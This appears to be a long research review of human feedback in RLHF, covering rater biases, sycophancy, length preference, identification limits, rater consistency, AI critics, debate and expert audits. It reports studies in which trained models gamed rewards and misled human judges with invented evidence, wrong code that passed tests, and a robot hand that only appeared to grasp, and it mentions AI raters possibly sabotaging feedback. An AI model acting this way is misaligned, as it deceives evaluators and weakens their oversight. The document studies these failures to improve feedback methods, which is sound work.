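Experiments with users support this explanation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews earlier work in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. A user who feels this way will give an honest thumbs-up, so filters for careless or hostile raters would not remove it.

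### Errors in confident text

Tone led raters in Hosking and Blunsom's experiments to misjudge answers, even though the raters had no opinion of their own to defend. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

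| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are based on only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the increase from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures for assertive answers is far too large to be explained by chance.

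Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with one written for a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. The researchers asked raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia when checking for errors. But checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a refusal, and a confident tone may make checking seem unnecessary.

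Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. This alone does not prove a bias, since better answers may deserve more confidence. However, factual errors affected overall scores much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore learn to favour accuracy only weakly, and possibly to favour a confident tone more strongly.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

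Training can make a bias worse if the policy learns to produce the kind of error that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to judge answers from before and after training.

On one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with one made for this task. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. On the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest available tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

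| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. After the model's training, the readers accepted most of the wrong answers, and a majority vote makes matters worse when raters are wrong more often than right. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes than before, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder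 to read and often passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong.

This evidence has become much weaker since publication. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the increases in the table are not reliable estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

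Whatever effect the bugs had on training, they don't explain why the judges accepted many wrong answers, including more than 40% of those from the untrained question-answering model. The time limit explains some of these mistakes. The judges had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Giving raters more time does not necessarily help them catch errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries had as long as they wanted and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

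### Length

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. In Hosking and Blunsom's data, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Hosking and Blunsom also cite a study in which people preferred ChatGPT's programming answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this partly to the answers' wordiness.

Policies exploit the preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement. The earlier experiments with summaries showed that an ensemble of reward models does not prevent this growth in length.

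A preference for longer answers is harder to classify as a bias than a missed factual error, because a longer answer may contain a useful example or warning that the shorter one leaves out. The preference is a mistake only insofar as raters reward length beyond the value of what it adds, and the comparisons alone do not show how much they do this.

### Why the data cannot separate bias from preference

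The same difficulty applies to every shared bias, and it follows from how preference data arise. Suppose that raters respond to an answer's apparent quality, which is the sum of its true quality q and a shared bias b. The probability that they prefer A to B is then

σ((q(A) + b(A)) − (q(B) + b(B))).

Now take any quantity h that differs between answers. Add it to the true quality of each answer and subtract it from the bias:

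new quality = q + h

new bias = b − h.

The sum is still q + b, so every comparison has the same probability as before. But the answers may rank differently under the new qualities. Two worlds with different best answers can therefore produce the same data, no matter how many raters there are or how many comparisons they make.

Afrin and Shihab use the same step in their proof that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all judges share. They require h to average zero over the possible answers to a prompt. This barely restricts h, because adding the same amount to every answer's score would not change the ranking.

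In the earlier example, raters chose the confident answer in 70% of the pairs, which gives it a lead of 0.85. At least three explanations could account for this preference.

| Explanation | True lead of the confident answer | Shared bias in its favour | Lead in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much worse, but its tone misleads raters | −2.00 | 2.85 | 0.85 |
| The answers are equally good, and tone decides | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
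| It is better, and tone has no effect | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

A cleaning method, a corrected loss or a vote produces the same result from the same data in all three cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. A method can favour one explanation by assuming, for instance, that raters are usually right, but the developer supplies that assumption, and it could be false.

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand and rewarded it for seeming to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. Adding more raters would not have helped, because they would have watched the same images and made the same mistake.

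Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reached a broader conclusion in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A planner may be rational, biased or even perverse. The same behaviour always fits several combinations. A rater who picks the confident answer might

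- want confident answers and choose perfectly,
- want hesitant answers and always choose the opposite of what they want, or
- want nothing in particular and pick confident answers out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work, because such extreme combinations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person, with particular values and biases, is likely to be more complex, so simplicity would tend to favour the wrong explanations. They conclude that learning what people want requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply these.

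Their result applies to any behaviour and any planner, while the argument about h requires only a shared error that adds to true quality. In both cases, the remedy is to bring in information from outside the choices.

### What modest assumptions can do

People infer each other's wishes every day despite their irrationality, so the assumptions needed to do this may be quite weak. One plausible assumption is that rewriting an answer in a more confident tone, with the same content, does not make it better. A developer could then show raters both versions and attribute any preference to tone.

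If raters choose the confident version 80% of the time, the bias from tone is ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. Subtracting it from the confident answer's lead of 0.85 in the example puts the hesitant right answer ahead by 0.54. If raters choose the confident version only 65% of the time, the bias is 0.62, and the wrong answer stays ahead by 0.23. Tone then explains only part of the original lead, and the rest may come from errors that raters miss whatever the tone.

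This calculation assumes that tone has the same effect on every pair and that a confident tone has no value of its own. The second assumption is questionable, since users benefit from justified confidence. But people can discuss and check it, which they cannot do with a choice between three explanations that fit the data equally well.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the bias from data instead of specifying it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated tasks to reproduce how a biased agent plans, then used the network to infer the agent's rewards. The method still needed either the true rewards for some tasks or an assumption that the agent was close to rational.

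Learning the bias sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the loss from that approximation far outweighed the gain. Better networks might reduce the loss, but the method would still need known rewards or an assumption about rationality.

The harm from a wrong model of rater bias depends on how the model is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) constructs cases in which a tiny error in the model of human behaviour leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. So an approximate model of raters can be useful, but a developer cannot assume that a small mistake in it will have small effects. Training a policy to produce high-scoring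 answers may also lead it to the cases in which the model of raters is most wrong.

### Correcting for a measurable feature

Correction is most practical when the bias follows a feature that a computer can measure. Length is the standard example. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, dealt with an AI judge that favoured long answers when ranking language models. In simplified form, they fitted

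P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality difference + β × length difference),

and then calculated which answer the judge would prefer if the length difference were zero. To separate the two effects, the regression has to restrict the quality term, for example by giving each language model one level of quality for all its answers. Differences in length among answers from the same model then reveal β.

The adjusted ranking was harder to manipulate by making answers longer or shorter, and its correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjusted judge therefore agrees better with human voters, but this agreement does not rule out bias, because the voters may favour long answers too.

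In training, a developer can subtract the estimated length effect from the reward. This overcorrects if longer answers are somewhat better. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to an answer's true quality, but raters behave as if it added 0.5. The regression finds β = 0.5 per 100 words, of which 0.2 is justified and 0.3 is bias.

Suppose answer A is 200 words longer than answer B. The extra length is worth 0.4, but raters credit it with 1.0. The table shows A's lead in two cases that differ in how much better B is in other respects.

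| Basis for A's lead | B otherwise better by 0.2 | B otherwise better by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Raters' choices | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Whole length effect removed | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Only the bias removed | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Removing the whole length effect wrongly puts B ahead in the first case, and leaving it in wrongly puts A ahead in the second. If B's other advantages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the uncorrected reward is wrong on 60% of such pairs and the fully corrected one on 40%. Full correction does better here only because bias makes up more than half of the length effect. If the justified part were 0.3 and the bias 0.2, the two figures would be reversed.

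Removing only the bias gives the right answer every time, but the developer has to know that the effect of 0.5 consists of 0.2 and 0.3, and the comparisons show only the total. This is the identification problem again, with h proportional to length.

An expert audit can estimate how much of a preference for longer answers is justified. Suppose experts judge 400 pairs in which one answer is 200 words longer and the two are otherwise equally good. If the justified effect is 0.2 per 100 words, the audit would estimate it to within about 0.1 either way, which is precise enough to rule out 0.5. This works only if the experts don't share the raters' excessive preference for length and the effect is roughly the same for different kinds of prompt. An extra 200 words may be worthwhile when the user asks for a medical explanation, but not when they ask for the capital of Peru.

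Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. Raters in all three of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets preferred agreeable answers when the user's factual claim was valid. Penalising all agreement would teach a policy to contradict users who are right. The researchers instead recommend checking how the preference varies with the claim's validity and other features, and reweighting the comparisons so that the data do not reward agreement where correction is needed. Someone must decide which claims are valid, and those judgements supply the outside information.

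A simpler correction changes the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When the reward model selected the best of several answers, this addition made its choices consistently less sycophantic. The modified model still did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. An instruction can make a reward model give more weight to truth, but does not enable it to identify which of two persuasive answers is true.

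Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not avoid the problem either. In another of their experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

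When a bias comes from a uniform group of raters, recruiting more varied people can help, as González Barman and colleagues argue. Community Alignment shows a small preference for agreement, which is compatible with this, though its different prompts and instructions could also explain the result. Recruiting varied raters helps less when they all lack the same evidence.

Any correction also leaves in place the biases that nobody has thought to measure. If a developer removes the reward for length, the policy may still earn a higher reward with a confident tone or an orderly list. Some features can be measured only after the damage is known. Wen and colleagues found that the incorrect programs from their trained model had a more complex structure and fewer helper functions. A penalty for complexity might make such programs easier to inspect, but it would not reveal which ones are wrong.

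### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which could be addressed within RLHF by better methods, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They class careless mistakes, raters' harmful opinions, hostile raters and a restricted view of the facts as tractable. They consider it fundamental that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well and that answers can mislead them. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. For example, they class careless mistakes as tractable although nobody can eliminate them entirely.

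Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy both as a tractable problem of raters' biases and as an example of the fundamental problem that people can be misled. Later evidence supports both views. Raters' preference for agreement varies so much between datasets that the way developers collect feedback may well affect it. But when crowdworkers cannot tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not help.

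The division also depends on what counts as RLHF. A developer who uses an expert audit to correct for length still trains a reward model on human comparisons, so most people would probably call the method RLHF. The name fits less well if the developer adds tests with known answers and bases most of the reward on them. Both remedies work because they add information that the raters' choices do not contain. Casper and colleagues class a restricted view as tractable, and a second camera would solve the problem for the robotic hand, but again only by adding information.

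Their distinction therefore still holds as a warning against expecting too much from better data processing, but a method's name is a poor guide to whether it can correct a shared bias. The identification argument gives a clearer test: whether anyone can get a trustworthy judgement of the answers from outside the raters' choices. A few hundred expert comparisons may be enough to correct a length bias. Correcting a bias toward agreement depends on whether someone can check the user's claim. If an answer contains an error that neither raters nor auditors can find, no correction of the comparisons will reveal it.

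## Improving the questions, the raters and the help they get

The corrections described so far treat each recorded choice as a preference plus some error. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every choice reflects a preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly random answers when public opinion surveys repeated a question months later. Many people had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A rater who has to pick one of two answers may do the same. Later processing cannot recover a preference that never existed, so the remedy has to come earlier, in the questions, the choice of raters or the help they get.

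### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each of which needs a different treatment:

- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference. Developers should leave it out or give it little weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so new wording can change it. Better questions may help.
- A measurement artifact comes from misreading the task or the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
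- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if it is not fully settled. It belongs in the training data.

A single response does not show which type it is, so the researchers propose asking again. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare a rater's responses across related items. However, raters can pass all these tests while interpreting the same question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may choose consistently. To detect this difference, developers have to interview raters or statistically compare how different groups respond to the same items.

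Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in two datasets, counting a conflict whenever one person gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, this happened in 20% of 683 pairs. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, it happened in 36% of 673 pairs.

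Both figures count some reasonable differences as conflicts. In 70 of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answer was not, so the rater may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms figure of 36% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in a way that should affect the score. It includes 106 cases in which raters correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, according to the classification in the researchers' appendix. The conflict rate also depends heavily on the choice of pairs, since a wider search in PRISM gives 55%.

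The other three PluriHarms pairs are a cleaner test, because each pair makes the same request twice in different words. Here 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one conflict, a rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the type partly from the content, so every conflict over a greeting unsurprisingly counted as a non-attitude. They also examined only conflicts, so these counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are in the rest of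 the data.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

To measure each rater's consistency across PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

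The filter's effect is probably smaller than 18.6%. The appendix reports 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. With 150 prompts, 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, and the filter alone would account for about 11%. Li and colleagues also wanted borderline cases, so they took nearly two thirds of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where small changes in the panel can reverse the verdict. Even a random half of the raters would reverse some of these verdicts.

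The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. A rater who scores a mild question about drugs 20 and a dangerous one 80 varies more within the theme than a rater who scores both 80. Since PluriHarms mixes levels of harm by design, some "inconsistent" raters may just be noticing the differences. This could help explain why the consistent raters were harsher.

Screening raters in advance would be difficult, because age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves the trained reward model.

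They also answer the objection that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that a response with no information needs different treatment from one that holds only under a particular wording. A flexible model could in principle treat them differently, but it would need repeated or reworded items to tell them apart, so developers would have to collect those either way.

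Another objection is that inconsistency is just inattention. The researchers reply that it also occurs among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. A further objection is that errors average out in practice, and they reply that errors in a consistent direction do not. They concede that they do not know how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects finished models.

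As for the objection about cost, a developer can find the worst raters cheaply by showing them some comparisons twice. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If each rater sees 20 comparisons twice and passes when at least 14 choices match, about 95% of raters who err 10% of the time would pass, compared with 6% of those who guess.

### Changing what raters are asked to judge

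The wording of a question can change what raters judge. A winning lottery ticket is a good outcome, but buying it was probably a poor decision. A rater comparing two people's actions might judge either the outcome or the decision, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one will misinterpret the rater's choice.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices fit the algorithm's assumption. Participants compared routes in a simple delivery game after learning how many points each event was worth. Under one model of their choices, only the points collected along the route matter:

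P(A preferred to B) = σ(points in A − points in B).

Under the other, what matters is regret, the total amount by which a route's moves fall short of the best available ones:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A).

The researchers displayed the points or the regret beside each path, trained raters to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The table shows how each change affected raters' choices and the reward function learned from those choices, compared with a control group.

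| Change | Towards points: choices | Towards points: learned reward | Towards regret: choices | Towards regret: learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Clear shift | Better | Clear shift | Better |
| Train raters in the same game | Clear shift | Worse | Clear shift | Better |
| Train raters, then use a new game | Clear shift | Better | No shift | Better |
| Change the question | Small shift | Better | No clear shift | Better |

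Displaying the number is impractical because the developer would already have to know the true rewards. The other changes are practical, but each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated each comparison as a separate observation. The learned reward also improved in one case where raters' choices had not shifted, which suggests that chance or some other effect of the training contributed. In a further experiment with unpredictable routes, a question designed to move choices towards one model moved them significantly towards another. Developers therefore need to test new wording rather than assume raters will read it as intended.

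Judging a delivery game is also very different from judging essays or advice. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) warned that some human problems may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of values in ordinary language. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that their competing models largely coincide when a language model gives a single answer, and they expect their approach to matter more for longer tasks.

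For language models, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing vague terms such as "high quality" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, and giving raters examples, though they did not test this advice. With separate questions, a developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts, but could do so openly. If the instructions tell raters to put accuracy before fluency, greater agreement may show only that the raters followed the instructions. Such an instruction is reasonable for a medical reference tool, but on contested moral questions, instructions can replace the raters' values with the designer's.

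### Ties and "cannot tell"

A forced choice between equally good answers adds random error. A tie option avoids this and fits easily into the usual loss. In the notation Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a tie counts as half a vote for each answer:

loss for a tie = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer. The loss is lowest at p = ½, so training moves the two scores together. A large number of coin tosses would have the same average effect, but a tie achieves it with one label.

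"Cannot tell" differs from a tie because one answer may be much better even though the rater does not know which. Recording it as a tie would teach the reward model that the answers are equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave such responses out instead. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of responses.

But removing unsure raters can strengthen a shared bias. In the example of 10,000 comparisons, raters choose the wrong answer 70% of the time on the confident-answer pairs. If 40% of these raters are unsure and guess at random, they make 20 wrong choices and 20 right ones out of every 100 choices by the whole group. Removing them leaves 50 wrong choices and 10 right ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 70% to 83%.

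If the unsure raters all follow the confident tone, removing them leaves 30 wrong choices and 30 right ones, so the bias disappears from the labels. A developer cannot know in advance which will happen, and raters who are misled without noticing will not choose "cannot tell". Some careless raters may choose it to avoid difficult work, so developers need to monitor its use.

### Practice, time and pay

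*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, collected unusually detailed data on raters' accuracy. Raters from the recruitment platform Prolific judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. More careful human raters had already labelled the sentences, and the researchers treated those labels as correct.

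Without help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, when the same pool had more practice. Taking a majority vote in the first wave raised accuracy by less, to 80.6%. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the extra practice, and better raters may have been more likely to return.

The raters also slowed down, from about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave to 13 across the experiments in the third, so some of the improvement may come from spending longer on each sentence. Only a trial that varied time and practice separately could show how much each contributed.

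A rater paid 50 cents per comparison earns $12 an hour by spending two and a half minutes on each, or $60 an hour by spending 30 seconds. Hourly pay removes this incentive to hurry but rewards working slowly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time limits and pay that does not penalise careful thought, but they report no experiment measuring how much either would help. Even with no deadline, people can miss serious errors.

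Qualified raters can also be unreliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. Developers therefore have more reason to select experts by their performance on similar tasks than by their credentials alone.

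### Help from AI critics and assistants

McAleese and colleagues trained "critic" models to write comments on faults in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead a rater to reject a correct program. Teams of people and critics found about as many real bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones, so people in this test helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

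The content of the help also matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On the 280 sentences where its confidence score was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. The researchers then split raters into ten groups, nine of which saw different parts of its output or a debate.

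Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved on the raters' unassisted accuracy of 69.3%, raising it to 73.3%. Raters given this evidence did not see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference within the margin of error. Also showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than without help when it was wrong.

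Evidence probably helped more than a verdict because raters could use a quotation even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But the overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest statistical support when nine groups share one baseline. In the third wave, when raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest form of help reduced accuracy.

An assistant can also bring its own bias. Suppose raters, who are right on only 30% of the confident-answer pairs, now adopt an AI's verdict half the time and otherwise judge as before. If the AI is right on a share h of these pairs, their accuracy is

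0.5h + 0.5 × 0.30.

More than half of the labels will be correct only if the assistant's accuracy, h, is above 70%. An assistant that is right 60% of the time would reduce the error rate from 70% to 55%, but the reward model would still score the wrong answers higher.

A developer can test for this kind of reliance by planting mistakes in the AI's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts first scored teaching videos alone and then saw an AI judge's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any scores. Comparing the experts' scores before and after they saw the AI's shows whether they correct its errors or copy them.

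### Debate when the judge knows less

For some tasks, neither raters nor ordinary experts can tell which answer is right. One proposal is to let two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person judges the debate, on the theory that each AI will expose the other's mistakes. Packt Hub reported that Irving and Askell proposed first using people in place of the AI debaters to find out which debate rules work, then applying the lessons to AI.

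Experiments with AI debaters have given mixed results. In Jain and colleagues' study, one group of raters saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. Their accuracy did not improve, although they did not over-rely on either argument. But the debate lasted only one turn, so neither side could answer the other. Earlier studies that Jain and colleagues review found that debate helps only when the debaters have knowledge that the judge lacks.

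*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to debate. People with differing prior beliefs judged difficult claims about COVID-19, either after a debate or with help from a single AI adviser, and the study concludes that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds a benefit for people. Because weaker models did not benefit in the same way, the result suggests caution about using them as judges to test a debate format meant for people.

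*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines how a debater could win without being right. The researchers planned to have 400 people each judge one AI debate. Some debates included features that might trigger a bias, such as jargon, a hidden fallacy, excessive length or a suggestive starting figure. The researchers hypothesised that these features would move judgements towards the side that used them, and the study concludes that such biases compromise debate.

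These results are compatible because debate can improve judgements when both sides argue normally and still be vulnerable to a policy rewarded for winning. If jargon persuades judges, training will reinforce it on both sides, and the judge may end up with two persuasive arguments that are hard to check.

### What an expert audit buys

An audit uses more careful judgement on a small sample. Suppose experts check a random 400 of the 10,000 comparisons. On average, they would find the following:

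| Type of pair | Checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 320 | 32 | 10%, give or take 3 points |
| Confident wrong answer against hesitant right one | 80 | 56 | 70%, give or take 10 points |
| All | 400 | 88 | 22%, give or take 4 points |

Even the low end of the estimated error rate for the confident-answer pairs is above one half, so the developer learns that raters usually get these pairs wrong. Nobody has to suspect tone beforehand, because the confident-answer pairs make up a fifth of the sample but contain 64% of the errors, and an expert who reads the 88 errors together has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

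The developer can then use the separate error rates in a corrected loss, or change the task, for instance by instructing raters to look up the main claim before choosing. A second audit of the same size would show whether this worked. If the error rate on confident-answer pairs fell from 70% to 50%, the estimated improvement would be 20 points, give or take 15. Detecting smaller improvements would take larger audits, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks.

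Once the developer knows which pairs cause trouble, it is more efficient to check equal numbers of each type. Checking 200 of each would narrow the margin of error for the confident-answer pairs from 10 points to about 6. A random audit can easily miss rare problems. If a bias affects 1% of comparisons, a sample of 400 contains about four affected comparisons, too few to establish a pattern.

Expert checks can cost more than the original labels. If each check takes 20 minutes and an expert charges $100 an hour, 400 checks cost about $13,300, while the 10,000 labels cost $5,000 at 50 cents each. The expense is easier to justify if the developer reuses the results to test raters, AI judges and reward models.

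An audit can also be wrong. Suppose the experts prefer the confident wrong answer in 30% of those pairs, and the raters also chose the wrong answer in every pair the experts got wrong. The experts would then disagree with the raters on only 40% of the pairs, not 70%, so the developer would conclude that the raters are usually right and leave the bias in place. Giving experts sources and enough time to check them makes this less likely. When the answers differ only in taste or values, experts have no special authority, and the audit may just replace the raters' preferences with the experts'.

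### Can developers do without human raters?

Developers can avoid many of these problems by collecting fewer human judgements. For code and mathematics, they can often use verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by running tests or comparing a result with a known answer. These rewards do not depend on a rater's mood or the tone of the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that verifiable rewards and synthetic feedback may make unstable preferences less important.

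They reply that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. No program can verify whether a refusal was too strict or a condolence letter was tactful. Even where tests exist, they check only what the people who wrote them thought to include. Verifiable rewards therefore remove a large group of tasks from the raters' work but leave them many of the tasks that are hardest to define.

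Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority of the first-wave raters. Combining AI and human judgments gave the best results. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and unassisted raters decided the other 15%, accuracy reached 89.3%. With raters who saw the AI's evidence, it reached 91.3%.

The evidence may account for only part of that last gain, because the assisted raters judged the sentences later and had more practice. In the third wave, the combination reached 90.3% when the raters had no help. Keeping people could also stop helping as AI improves. A majority of the assisted raters was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, so those raters would no longer improve the result if the AI were right on 85% of them.

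Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even so. First, AI systems may have weaknesses that people do not share, so a system that uses both is harder to exploit. Second, an AI rater might sabotage the process, and society has more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Third, people are by definition the authority on what people want. This last reason holds however capable AI becomes, but it assumes that people have preferences to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues question.

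Replacing raters with AI also moves human judgement to other parts of the process. Developers train AI judges on human labels or test them by how well they agree with people. In constitutional AI, where a model evaluates answers against written principles, people write and approve the principles. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the same problems there. People may endorse a principle they have never seriously considered, or respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". But a developer who needs a few hundred human judgements instead of hundreds of thousands can repeat questions, vary the wording and give people time to check the facts.
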